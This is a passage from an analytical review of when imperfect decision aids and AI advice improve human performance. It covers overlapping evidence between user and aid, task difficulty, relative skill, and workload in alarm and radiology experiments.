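Working alone, the user has an expected squared error of 1 / (τ0 + τH). If she knew how the aid's cues related to hers and made ideal use of its estimate, the aid would add this much to her total precision:

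new precision = (1 − λ)² / (1/τA − λ²/τH).

When the user's evidence and the aid's don't overlap, the aid adds its full precision. If both have a precision of 1 and the overlap is 0.67, the aid adds only 0.20. A third of the aid's cues are new to the user, but she sees them only as part of an average that includes the cues she already had.

A user who ignores the overlap instead weights each source by its precision, as if they were all independent. Her expected squared error is

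1/T + 2λτA/T², where T = τ0 + τH + τA.

The first term is the error she would have if the sources really were independent, and the second is the cost of the overlap. Comparing this with her error alone gives the break-even condition. The aid helps her only if

τA > (τ0 + τH) × (2λ − 1).

When the overlap is below one half, the right-hand side is negative, so any aid helps, however weak. Above one half, the aid needs a minimum precision to help, and that minimum rises with the overlap.

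If τ0 and τH are both 1 and the overlap is 0.67, the user's error without the aid is 0.500, and the aid starts to help at a precision of 2 × 0.34 = 0.68. The table below splits the aid's effect into the value of its new information and the penalty for using it badly, the two parts of the identity that Amin and colleagues proved for squared error.

| Aid's precision | Value of new information | Penalty for double counting | Error of user with aid | Error of aid alone |
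|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.009 | 0.020 | 0.511 | 0.769 |
| 0.68 | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.500 | 0.595 |
| 1.00 | 0.045 | 0.027 | 0.482 | 0.500 |
| 1.30 | 0.073 | 0.036 | 0.463 | 0.435 |

At a precision of about 1.10 or higher, the aid alone does better than the user with the aid. An ideal user with the aid would always do at least as well as the aid alone, so this user does worse only because she counts the shared evidence twice.

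The user and the aid together therefore outperform either one alone in the range from 0.68 to 1.10. More overlap narrows this range from both ends, and for these precisions the range disappears at an overlap of 0.75. Beyond that, whichever is more precise should work alone. Above an overlap of about 0.81, no possible aid helps this user, because an aid precise enough to help would need more cues that she lacks, which would lower the overlap.

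But a weak aid does little harm. At an overlap of 0.67, it never raises the user's squared error by more than about 2 percent. Even with complete overlap, the formula gives a maximum increase of 12.5 percent, whatever the precisions. Double counting alone can't produce losses as large as some in the experiments on unreliable aids.

Making an aid more capable doesn't necessarily reduce the overlap between its evidence and the user's. Amin and colleagues show that if an aid gains cues at random from a fixed pool, the overlap stays close to the share of the pool the user already knows. Giving the aid a new kind of data, such as readings from a sensor the user can't see, would reduce the overlap.

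These results assume that all errors follow normal distributions and that the loss from an error equals its square. They also assume that the aid reports a numerical estimate, not just a yes or no, and that the user knows exactly how precise she and the aid are. Her only mistake is to weight the two sources by their precision as if they were independent, ignoring the evidence they share.

### Break-even reliability for yes-or-no decisions

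Precision is hard to compare with a figure like 70 percent. Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, adapt the model to yes-or-no decisions in which both answers are equally common. The aid still reveals how strong its evidence is. If the user ignores the overlap and gives the aid full weight, their result can be written in terms of sensitivity:

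break-even d' of the aid = d' of the user × √(2λ − 1).

Converting this to the share of cases that an unbiased aid must get right gives these break-even points:

| User alone right | Overlap of 0.6 | Overlap of 0.75 | Overlap of 0.9 | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 59% | 64% | 68% | 70% |
| 80% | 65% | 72% | 77% | 80% |
| 90% | 72% | 82% | 87% | 90% |

When the overlap is one half or less, any aid that is better than chance helps. For someone who is right 90 percent of the time, the break-even point therefore ranges from 50 to 90 percent, depending only on the overlap.

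Giving the aid too little weight protects a user who double counts. Kong and colleagues show that if she gives its evidence a fraction β of full weight, the aid can harm her only when the overlap is above 1 − β/2. At a quarter of full weight, for example, no aid can harm her unless the overlap is above 0.875. But she also gains less from a strong aid, so the best weight depends on how good the aid is and how much its evidence overlaps with hers.

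Overlap in these models implies that the user and the aid tend to err on the same cases. It was therefore not necessarily high in the experiments behind the 70 percent figure, even though Wickens and Dixon included only those in which users could see all the raw data. In the gauge experiment, the researchers fixed the numbers of correct and incorrect alarms in advance. Unless they placed the errors on the readings that students found hardest, the voice's errors were independent of the students', and the overlap was close to zero. Double counting would then not explain why those students did worse.

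### Do people count shared evidence twice?

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists and chest X-rays from 324 patients. The experimenters showed them X-rays either alone or with an AI system's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI used only the X-ray. Most of the medical conditions have no definitive test, so the experimenters scored each answer against the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

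The area under the curve (AUC) measures accuracy as the chance that a random patient with a condition gets a higher score than a random patient without it. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78 percent of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment reached 0.88, so even ideal use of both would have added little to the AI alone.

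When radiologists could see the AI's predictions, their stated probabilities were about 18 percent closer to those predictions, but on average they were no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4 percent. The AI helped when it predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent, but made radiologists less accurate when its prediction was uncertain.

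Giving an aid too little weight can't do harm by itself, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for another mistake by studying 68 radiologists who had judged the same patients with and without the AI. Even among patients with the same correct answer, radiologists working alone tended to give higher probabilities when the AI's prediction was higher, which confirms that the radiologists and the AI drew on overlapping evidence.

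Agarwal and colleagues compared three models of how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own. The model in which they treated the two as independent fitted much better than the two models that allowed for dependence, with a misfit score of 3.25 compared with 32.22 and 29.27. In that model, radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88. An ideal user would give both a weight of 1 after allowing for the overlap.

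Ignoring shared evidence can even lead a user to revise her opinion in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI gives a 40 percent chance of a condition that few patients have. A radiologist who has already seen a suspicious shadow might have expected a higher figure, and should then become less worried, even though the AI's figure by itself would be evidence for the condition. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that in 22.5 percent of assessments, the AI's prediction pointed one way by itself and the other way given what the radiologist knew. On average in those cases, seeing the prediction moved the radiologists' probabilities 0.042 further from the experts' verdict, while ideal use would have moved them 0.085 closer.

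This is good evidence that radiologists neglected the overlap, but it is indirect, because the researchers had to use each radiologist's stated probabilities to infer what she knew. They also had not preregistered the comparison of models.

An experiment with non-experts suggests the opposite. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, asked 377 US residents to judge from photographs whether people were over 21. For each of 160 photographs, participants stated a probability, saw which answer an AI rated more likely, "over 21" or "under 21", and could then revise their own. The AI answered "over 21" for 82.5 percent of the people who were over 21 and 30 percent of those who were not. The experimenters gave half the participants information about these rates.

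A participant who was 59 percent sure that someone was over 21 should have become about 80 percent sure if they treated the AI's agreement as independent evidence. In the group that had the rates, participants who were at least 59 percent sure hardly changed their answers on average when the AI agreed. They changed them much more when it contradicted a confident opinion. A model that assumed people ignore the dependence also predicted their answers less accurately than two other models, in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the AI's recommendation.

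This finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that people routinely treat agreement as new confirmation. But it doesn't show that the participants recognized that the evidence overlapped, since they may have seen no reason to revise an opinion the AI shared. They also saw only a verdict, whereas the radiologists saw a probability, which may lead people to combine it with their own.

Knowing how reliable an aid is isn't enough for users to avoid double counting. Kovach and colleagues point out that a correct revision depends on how often the AI gives each answer for photographs that look to the participant like the current one. Users can't work this out from the AI's average rates across all photographs, and few could learn it without a lot of feedback.

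### Has anyone measured overlap?

Amin and colleagues left measuring overlap to future work. Kong and colleagues have since estimated it from ChatBench, a study in which crowd workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with help from an AI model, either GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They analysed 2,199 pairs of answers from 315 workers, whose accuracy rose from 61 to 82 percent with the AI.

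The paper's preferred method compares the questions that were hard for people with those that were hard for the AI. It gives an overlap of 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for Llama. Across both models, the overlap was about 0.20 for mathematics, 0.04 for physics and zero for moral reasoning. A second method, which infers overlap from the weight workers gave to the AI, gives 0.48 for GPT-4o and 0.37 for Llama. Its estimate for GPT-4o is almost seven times that of the first method, and the two methods give opposite results for which AI overlaps more with people.

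These estimates are all below one half, so in Kong and colleagues' model, double counting could not have made either AI harmful, even to workers who gave it full weight. The workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the ideal weight. The data ruled out that workers ignored the overlap completely, but could not show how much they allowed for it.

A radiologist and a program that read the same X-ray probably share much more evidence than a crowd worker and a language model do. Agarwal and colleagues showed that the radiologists' evidence and the AI's were dependent, but did not estimate the overlap coefficient. Kong and colleagues note that their method would work on such data. Nobody seems to have published an estimate for experts who examine the same images or readings as their aid, so we don't know whether their overlap is above one half.

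## Task difficulty and the user's own skill

People usually want help most on the cases they find hardest. Whether an aid can help more on those cases depends on what makes them hard. Glare can make a gauge hard for a person to read without affecting a sensor wired to the machine, but a blurred X-ray is blurred for both the radiologist and the software.

A harder task lowers the user's unaided accuracy. This lowers the accuracy an aid needs to break even, because the user makes more mistakes that the aid can correct and gives fewer right answers that it can spoil. The aid may also be less accurate on harder cases, which can cancel the gain. A user's lack of skill lowers the break-even point too, but it doesn't make the aid less accurate.

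### Steady and uneven aids

The table compares two aids for a hypothetical user who is right on 90 percent of easy cases and 65 percent of hard ones, when half of all cases are hard. Both aids are right 75 percent of the time overall. The steady aid is equally accurate on easy and hard cases, while the uneven aid is right on 95 percent of easy cases and 55 percent of hard ones. The table uses the earlier break-even formula, with the average uptake rates of 34 percent for correct advice and 20 percent for wrong advice. Changes are in percentage points.

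| | Easy cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| User alone right | 90% | 65% |
| Break-even reliability | 84% | 52% |
| Steady aid right | 75% | 75% |
| Change with the steady aid | −2.0 | +5.7 |
| Uneven aid right | 95% | 55% |
| Change with the uneven aid | +2.3 | +0.7 |

When the user consults the aid on every case, she gains a similar amount from either one: 1.9 points with the steady aid and 1.5 with the uneven one. If she consults it only on cases she finds hard, her overall gain rises to 2.8 points with the steady aid but falls to 0.3 with the uneven one. Consulting the uneven aid only on easy cases would gain her more, 1.2 points, but few people would think of doing that.

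Real aids are often more reliable on some cases than on others. To make their ship aid realistic, Pharmer and colleagues had it make no errors on easy cases and many on hard ones. Someone who knows only that an aid is right 75 percent of the time can't tell whether it will help on the cases where she needs it.

### Judging shapes with a good aid and a useless one

Zhang and colleagues varied difficulty and reliability in the same experiment. They asked 36 students at National Cheng Kung University in Taiwan to judge, as quickly and accurately as possible, whether a shape was closer to a circle or to an ellipse. There were four shapes, ranging from more elliptical to more circular. The two at the ends were easy to classify and the two in the middle were hard.

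Each student did 400 trials alone, 400 with an aid that was right 82 percent of the time and 400 with one that was right 50 percent of the time, in separate sessions of about an hour. With only two possible answers, the 50 percent aid was no better than guessing. A different cartoon figure presented each aid's answers, and students received feedback after every trial. Each aid seems to have been as accurate on hard shapes as on easy ones.

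Neither aid changed accuracy much. Compared with working alone, students with the 82 percent aid were about one percentage point more accurate on hard shapes and 0.7 points less accurate on easy ones, and both differences could be due to chance. The reported differences imply that the 50 percent aid lowered accuracy by at most about one point on hard shapes and by about half a point on easy ones.

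Students took significantly longer to reach a correct answer with the 50 percent aid than alone, by about 27 milliseconds if one works back from the test statistics. With the 82 percent aid, they were not significantly slower than alone. Students' accuracy with the 50 percent aid was much the same whether its advice was right or wrong, so they had apparently learned to disregard its answers. The aid still slowed them slightly, perhaps because they couldn't help reading those answers.

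These results exclude four of the 36 students, whose accuracy on hard shapes fell below 50 percent when the 82 percent aid was wrong. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that they weren't engaged in the task. But students who found the shapes hard could sensibly have copied an aid that was right 82 percent of the time, which would produce the same pattern. Excluding them probably makes the aid look less influential than it was.

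Zhang and colleagues also calculated a "capacity coefficient", which compares the speed of aided and unaided responses at every moment of the trial:

C(t) = ln F(t) without the aid / ln F(t) with the aid,

where F(t) is the share of responses that people have made by time t. A value of 1 means that the aid makes no difference to speed, a higher value that people respond faster with it, and a lower value that they respond more slowly. For example, if people have made 50 percent of their unaided responses and 60 percent of their aided ones by a certain time, C is 0.69 / 0.51, or about 1.36.

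The coefficient, averaged over the whole response period, was not significantly different from 1 in most conditions. It was significantly below 1 only when either aid gave wrong advice about an easy shape. Students used the aids somewhat more efficiently on hard shapes than on easy ones, as expected if help matters more when the baseline is lower.

In a second experiment, another 36 students did the same task, but the two aids and the unaided trials came in random order. This time, the 82 percent aid clearly helped on hard shapes, where students were 0.63 standard deviations more accurate with it than alone. On easy shapes, neither aid made a significant difference to accuracy. (The paper's discussion says that reliability had no significant effect in this experiment, but its own results show that it did.)

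The second experiment also shows that an aid can be above the break-even point on one measure and below it on another. Across all shapes, students with the 82 percent aid were more accurate than they were alone but slightly slower. With the 50 percent aid they were even slower, by 0.31 standard deviations relative to working alone, but their accuracy was not statistically significantly lower. Under the rules of Wickens and Dixon's 2007 review, the 50 percent aid would score −1 for speed and 0 for accuracy. Its reliability was 20 percentage points below the review's threshold, but the only clear harm to these students was a delay of a fraction of a second.

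### Earlier experiments on difficulty

Pilots in a cockpit experiment also benefited from an alert only on hard cases. Xu, Wickens and Rantanen (2007), in *Effects of conflict alerting system reliability and task difficulty*, had 24 pilots watch a simulated traffic display on which another aircraft approached their own. The pilots had to estimate where and when the two would be closest. A three-level alert indicated roughly how near the other aircraft would pass. It was right on 83 percent of trials, and its errors were half misses and half false alarms. Other pilots judged the same encounters without the alert.

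About half of the pilots with the alert depended on it, and they did so more on difficult encounters. On those encounters, their distance estimates were better than the unaided pilots' when the alert was right and no worse when it was wrong. A conference version of the study, *Pilots' Conflict Detection with Imperfect Conflict Alerting System* (2005), adds that the pilots who benefited did so only on difficult encounters. Selecting pilots who benefited guarantees a benefit but not which encounters it comes from, so the contrast between easy and difficult encounters is informative.

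Surprisingly, wrong alerts did no harm. The alert seems to have led pilots to inspect the traffic display more closely, which would have helped them notice when it was wrong. However, pilots with the alert underestimated how much time remained before the closest approach. Xu and colleagues concluded that such an alert is useful at least while its reliability stays above 80 percent. They tested only one level of reliability, so 80 percent is not an estimate of the break-even point.

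Other experiments have not found that aids help more on hard tasks. Kneeland, Houpt and Bennett (2021), in *Exploring the Performance Consequences of Target Prevalence and Ecological Display Designs*, gave people an aid for quick judgments and varied how hard the judgments were, how rare the targets were and how the display combined the aid with the task. According to Zhang and colleagues, who used the same capacity analysis, people in that experiment were no more efficient with the aid than without it, and difficulty made no difference. Yamani and McCarley (2018) found that people used an aid more efficiently when the task was easier, the opposite of Zhang and colleagues' result.

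The disagreement is mostly about speed. The time needed to read an aid's answer depends on the display, so results on speed understandably vary from one laboratory to another. The accuracy results from Zhang and colleagues' second experiment and from the pilots both show gains on hard cases and none on easy ones. Both studies were small and used aids that were right 82 and 83 percent of the time, so they support the first effect of difficulty but do not establish how far it lowers the break-even point.

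### Mistakes on easy cases

Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) as evidence that an aid's mistakes on easy cases reduce trust and use more than its mistakes on hard cases, because users notice them more readily. Participants looked for targets with the help of an imperfect aid. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy trials or difficult ones. The second also compared misses with false alarms, using aids that erred only on difficult trials or on both easy and difficult ones.

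This loss of trust is reasonable if an aid that fails on easy cases is likely to do even worse on hard ones, as people generally do. But software can fail on a case that anyone would find easy and still do well on cases that people find hard. Users who then ignore it on hard cases lose the help that would have been most useful to them. In the example above, the steady aid is wrong on a quarter of the cases its user finds easy, so she has many chances to notice its mistakes. The uneven aid is wrong on only one easy case in 20, so it would probably seem more trustworthy, although it is almost no use to her on hard cases.

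How hard people think a task is can affect their use of an aid as much as how hard it actually is. Zhang and colleagues describe a visual search experiment by Schwark and colleagues (2010) in which participants used an aid more when the experimenters labelled the task as difficult, whatever its actual difficulty. When a task with that label also carried a higher reward, they relied more on themselves. In route-planning experiments by De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis (2003), the difference between people's trust in an automatic planner and their confidence in themselves strongly predicted whether they used the planner, and they tended to favour their own abilities. A user whose confidence exceeds her skill may therefore ignore an aid whose reliability is well above her break-even point.

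### Who is better at the task

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the largest body of evidence on skill. It pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, and compared experiments in which the person was better than the AI with those in which the AI was better. Every experiment measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combinations, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so nearly all of these systems were decision aids or something close to them.

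The results are in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d with a correction for small samples. The last two columns compare people using AI against different baselines.

| Better alone | Comparisons | Against people alone | Against the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 249 | +0.73 | −0.53 |
| Person | 121 | +0.39 | +0.39 |
| All experiments | 370 | +0.64 | −0.23 |

The comparison that matters for break-even reliability is with people working alone. By that comparison, people gained from using AI whether the person or the AI was better at the task, and they gained more when the AI was better. But when the AI was better, people using it did worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, both columns show the comparison with people alone, so the figures are equal.

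The gain of 0.39 is the most important figure for the break-even point. It means that AI systems less accurate than their users still improved the users' performance on average. If joint performance always fell between the person's and the AI's, this figure would be negative. People must have accepted a larger share of the AI's correct advice than of its wrong advice, or used the advice to improve their answers in some other way, so their break-even point was typically below their own accuracy.

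One experiment in the analysis, by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, shows that relative skill can make a difference. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying pictures of birds.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Bird pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding whether to trust themselves or the AI. The formula for joint accuracy supports this, assuming the person and the AI err independently. Even with no ability to tell good advice from bad, people could have reached 69 percent accuracy on the reviews by switching to the AI's answer in 78 percent of disagreements. To reach 90 percent on the birds, they would have had to accept at least 65 percent of the correct advice, even if they rejected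 all the wrong advice. Some participants also saw descriptions of how accurate the AI was on the type of case in front of them, which may have helped them tell good advice from bad.

At the average uptake rates, an AI that is right 73 percent of the time would improve the accuracy of someone who is right 81 percent of the time by only 0.3 points, far less than the nine points in the bird result. Berger and colleagues' datasets showed no systematic relation between skill and the ability to judge advice, so Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation may not apply widely.

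Small experiments tended to report larger gains over people alone, perhaps because researchers were less likely to publish small experiments without a gain. If so, the average gain of 0.39 is too high. However, some experiments were counted as ones where the person was better because their unaided participants happened to do unusually well, which makes the gain from AI look smaller than it was. Results also varied widely between experiments, so an average gain doesn't mean that most AI systems weaker than their users were helpful.

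Formal expertise mattered much less than relative skill. Experts and non-experts both gained about 0.65 standard deviations over working alone. Researchers usually give experts tasks that are hard even for experts, with AI systems built for those tasks, which helps explain why the gains were similar. A specialist may be less accurate than her software, even though a layperson may be more accurate than a poor program for recognising birds.

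The newer analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, which uses almost entirely different studies, is less favourable to weak aids. It found no clear gain over working alone when the person was stronger than the aid. That result rests on 54 experiments, about half as many as the earlier one, and the tasks also differed, since many involved writing or creating something. In both analyses a relatively stronger aid helped more, but their findings differ on whether an aid weaker than its user usually helps at all.

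Lack of practice may partly explain why people often use aids poorly. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the 74 papers in the 2024 analysis and found that studies had a median of 30 trials and typically gave people no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback. With feedback, people using the AI did slightly better than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = 0.12). Without it, they did slightly worse (g = −0.17), though the evidence for a difference between the two conditions was tentative.

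The contrast was sharper when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations, g was 0.30 when users got feedback and −0.31 when they didn't. The first figure comes from only 24 comparisons, and no study in the set varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the gap. But people plausibly need feedback to learn which cases an aid handles well. Zhang and colleagues' students, for example, had feedback on hundreds of trials with each aid and learned to disregard the answers of a useless one.

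## Other tasks and workload

Alarms are most useful to people who have something else to do. For example, an operator may have to steer a vehicle and also watch its engine gauges. Without an alarm, she has to keep glancing at the gauges, and she steers less well while she does. If she trusts an alarm to sound whenever something fails, she can ignore the gauges until it sounds and concentrate on steering. If she knows it misses failures, she still has to check the gauges. If it often sounds when nothing is wrong, she either stops steering to check a healthy engine or learns to respond slowly.

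An aid can therefore improve one task while making another worse, and it has a separate break-even reliability for each. For the job as a whole, it breaks even when the gain on one task matters as much as the loss on the other. Two experimenters can reach opposite conclusions about the same aid if one scores only the gauges and the other scores only the steering. Wickens and Dixon's estimate of 70 percent combines both kinds of score.

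### Simulated unmanned aircraft

In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) had people fly a simulated unmanned aircraft, 32 in one experiment and 24 in another. The participants, some of them licensed pilots, followed a route, searched the ground for targets and watched four gauges for system failures. An aid sounded an alert when it registered a failure. According to Dixon and colleagues, the gauges had green and red zones and took very little thought to read, so the difficulty was finding time to look at them.

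People with the less reliable aids did worse than people with none. Rein and colleagues list two effects for each of two aids with a reliability of 64 percent. The effects were −0.78 and −0.42 standard deviations with the aid prone to false alarms, and −0.68 and −0.43 with the aid prone to misses. Only the larger loss in each pair was statistically significant.

Rein and colleagues don't say which task each effect is for, but Dixon and Wickens found that false alarms were associated with worse detection of system failures, and misses with worse performance on the other tasks. The −0.78 is therefore probably for the gauges and the −0.68 for the other tasks. If so, both aids were below the break-even point on both tasks, but which aid looked worse depended on the task scored.

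Even the study's 80 percent reliable aid had small negative effects, neither significant. The study split only a few dozen people into several groups, so an aid with a small true benefit could easily have produced these results. They are better evidence that the aid didn't help much than that it did harm.

### Where the pilots looked

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) repeated part of this work with an eye tracker and 39 student pilots. Each pilot faced ten system failures. Some began while the pilot was only flying (low workload), and others while the pilot was operating a camera to inspect a target (high workload). The pilot had 30 seconds to detect each failure.

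One group had no aid and another had a perfect aid. The third group's aid gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and the fourth group's aid gave one false alarm and missed three failures. Wickens and colleagues describe both imperfect aids as 60 percent reliable, apparently because each made four errors for every ten failures.

| | No aid | Perfect aid | Prone to false alarms | Prone to misses |
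|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent looking at the gauges | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Time spent looking at the search window | 50.0% | 58.7% | 56.4% | 45.5% |
| Targets found | 89% | 82% | 75% | 61% |
| Failures caught, low workload | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Response time, low workload | 7.2 s | 2.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Failures caught, high workload | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |
| Response time, high workload | 11.5 s | 4.8 s | 23.3 s | 14.8 s |

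The first three rows cover only periods of low workload. Pilots with the perfect aid looked at the gauges less than half as much as pilots with no aid, and spent the time saved looking at the search window. Pilots with the miss-prone aid also had to supervise it, and they looked at the gauges more than pilots with no aid, though the difference was of borderline statistical significance.

Their search for targets seems to have suffered, but the differences between groups in targets found were not quite significant (p = 0.10). Pilots with the perfect aid looked at the search window more than unaided pilots but found no more targets. Performance on the pilots' most important task, flying to assigned targets and reporting on them, hardly changed with any of the aids. Pilots evidently protected that task at the expense of everything else, so an experimenter who scored only that task would have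 concluded that reliability made no difference.

On the gauges, the effect of the imperfect aids depended on workload. When workload was low, every pilot caught the failure, and pilots with either imperfect aid responded about four seconds sooner than pilots with none. When it was high, pilots with the imperfect aids caught far fewer failures than unaided pilots and responded more slowly. This difference between workloads was highly significant, although the groups had only about eight pilots each. For the same gauges and aids, the break-even point was below 60 percent at low workload and above 60 percent at high workload.

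The aid prone to false alarms did surprisingly badly at busy moments, given that it announced nine out of ten failures. The eye-tracking data suggest why. Pilots with the perfect or the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges about 4 seconds after an alert. Those with the aid prone to false alarms took 16 seconds, almost as long as unaided pilots took to look after a failure began (19 seconds). Apparently, they had stopped treating alerts as urgent but had not gone back to checking the gauges as often as a busy pilot with no aid would.

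Wickens and colleagues also estimate that these pilots spent a further 7.5 seconds verifying the failure once they had looked. That figure is doubtful because unaided pilots responded after 11.5 seconds on average, sooner than their average first look. The two averages can't come from the same failures unless pilots sometimes noticed a failure without looking straight at it.

False alarms can also disturb the other task directly. In a dissertation on conflict alerts, Colcombe found that aids with higher false alarm rates led to larger steering errors and less accurate working memory on the tasks people were doing at the same time. Auditory alerts tended to draw attention away from those tasks immediately.

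### The Berlin experiment

*Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) gives the full results of the Berlin flight simulation, in which students steered, managed fuel and watched four gauges. There were five groups of 13 students, and 16 failures occurred in each ten-minute block. The alarms sometimes missed a failure but never gave a false warning. The experimenters told students that all three tasks mattered equally and that the alarm was imperfect, but not how often it was wrong.

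The table combines these results with figures on how many of the alarm's misses students caught themselves, which come from the earlier conference paper by Onnasch and colleagues. A higher steering error is worse.

| Alarm's hit rate | All failures caught | Alarm's misses caught by students | Steering error, first block | Steering error, last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 73% | – | 132 | 125 |
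| 68.75% | 91% | 75% | 118 | 127 |
| 75% | 92% | 71% | 136 | 127 |
| 87.5% | 93% | 58% | 145 | 128 |
| 93.75% | 96% | 51% | 138 | 130 |

Students with the weakest alarm caught 75 percent of the failures it missed, about the same share as students with no alarm caught overall. They went on monitoring as if they had no alarm, and the failures it flagged were a bonus. If they had responded to every alarm and caught 73 percent of the remaining failures, they would have caught

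0.6875 + 0.3125 × 0.73 = 0.92

of all failures, close to the 91 percent they achieved.

An alarm that never sounds falsely is unlikely to worsen performance on the task it supports. Students with the weakest alarm would have done worse than the unaided group only if they had caught fewer than 14 percent of the failures it missed. By the same arithmetic, users of an alarm that flagged only 30 percent of failures would match the unaided group if they caught 62 percent of the rest.

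Students with better alarms caught fewer of the alarm's misses, so they seem to have watched the gauges less carefully, though the differences between groups were not significant. Onnasch and colleagues describe a similar result from Bailey and Scerbo (2007), who gave people aids that were 87, 98 or 99.7 percent reliable. People with a highly reliable aid caught fewer of its misses and took longer to notice them. In the Berlin experiment, catching fewer misses had little effect on the total number of failures caught, because the best alarm missed only one failure per block. Its users caught 96 percent of failures, and would have caught about 98 percent if they had watched as carefully as the unaided students.

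Onnasch and colleagues argue that the weakest alarm hurt its users' steering, because they lost their early lead on that task as their gaze moved to the gauges. They think these students trusted the alarm at first, discovered how much it missed, and then had to take over the monitoring themselves.

That is plausible, but even in the last block they steered about as well as students with no alarm. With 13 students in a group, the good start may have been partly luck. Students also rated their workload after each block, and the only significant effect was a fall in all groups over time. Compared with having no alarm, the weakest alarm greatly improved detection, and by the end it did not measurably worsen steering or workload. Its disadvantage was only relative to the better alarms, whose users could look at the gauges less.

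Students with the two best alarms looked at the steering display more than the others did, but steered no better than students with no alarm. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that all the students were already steering as well as they could, though they acknowledge that they thought of this explanation only after seeing the results. As with the pilots' search for targets, an aid can free attention for another task without improving performance on it.

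Half an hour may also be too short to show the strain of making up for a weak alarm. Onnasch and colleagues warn that people might not be able to keep doing so for longer. Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, had 131 people do surveillance tasks with several simulated unmanned aircraft for two hours at low workload. Accuracy on the harder task fell over time, especially with less reliable automation. This supports the warning, but comparing more and less reliable automation can't show whether people would have stayed accurate for longer without any.

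### Do busy people need a better aid?

A heavier workload could either lower or raise the reliability an aid needs. People do worse on their own when they are busy, so a less reliable aid can still improve on their performance. Someone with no time to watch a gauge will miss nearly every failure, and even a poor alarm will catch some of them. Wickens and colleagues expected the benefits of automation to grow with workload for this reason. But a busy person also has less time to check whether the aid is right, so she may follow its mistakes or ignore it when it is correct.

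The break-even formula for accepting and rejecting advice can represent both effects of workload. Workload reduces the user's unaided accuracy, which lowers the break-even point. It may also leave her less able to tell correct from wrong advice, which moves the ratio of the two uptake rates (W / C) towards 1 and raises the break-even point. The table starts from the average ratio of 0.59 and uses invented accuracies.

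| User | Right when working alone | W / C | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has plenty of time | 90% | 0.59 | 84% |
| Busy, still judges advice as well | 70% | 0.59 | 58% |
| Busy, can't judge advice | 70% | 1 | 70% |
| Busy, can't judge advice, but still good at the task | 88% | 1 | 88% |

A poor aid is more worthwhile under high workload if the workload mainly harms the user's own work, and less worthwhile if it mainly harms her ability to judge the aid.

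The pilots resemble the case in the last row. Without an aid, they still caught 92 percent of failures at busy moments, compared with 100 percent at quiet ones, so a poor aid could improve their detection only a little but could worsen it a lot. Checking an alert took only a glance, but a pilot inspecting a target had to interrupt the inspection to do it.

The Berlin students were also busy, with three tasks at once, but they gained from every alarm. Without one, they missed more than a quarter of the failures. They also had no reason to doubt an alarm, because none was false, and they only had to find which of four gauges had moved. A weak aid should be worth having in these conditions, because the user does badly alone and can act on the aid's signal quickly and safely. This is a reasonable guess at why the two experiments had opposite results, but they differed in many other ways, and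 nobody has tested it directly.

In the pilots' experiment, the quality of the aid mattered more when they were busy. The perfect aid saved them 5.0 seconds per failure at quiet moments and 6.7 seconds at busy ones. The imperfect aids saved about 4 seconds at quiet moments but added between 3 and 12 at busy ones. A buyer who tests an aid in calm conditions could therefore overestimate a poor aid and slightly underestimate a good one.

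Some users are too busy to consult the aid, so it can neither help nor harm them, however reliable it is. In the FAA's simulation, for example, air traffic controllers had no time for warnings on a secondary display.

Earlier research suggests that time pressure on a single task may make people rely more on a decision aid (Rieger and Manzey, 2020). *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes the main evidence, a 2009 study by Rice and Keller. With enough time, people in that study tended to ignore the recommendations of a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid itself. Under time pressure, they tended to follow the recommendations and did at least as well as the aid. The later paper found that the benefits were limited, as its title indicates.

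Greater compliance can be expected to help only people whose aid is more accurate than they are. Someone in a hurry who copies an aid less accurate than she is loses accuracy, but with more time she might have rejected enough of its mistakes to benefit from it.

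## False alarms and misses

A false alarm and a miss lower an aid's reliability by the same amount, but they affect its user differently. False alarms reduce compliance. A user who has checked several and found nothing wrong may respond to the next one late or not at all, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Misses reduce reliance, because a user who has found failures that the aid missed goes back to checking for herself.

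If the two effects are separate, a designer can choose between slower responses to alarms and poorer performance on other tasks. If false alarms also reduce reliance, they cause both problems, and an aid prone to them must be more accurate to match unaided performance.

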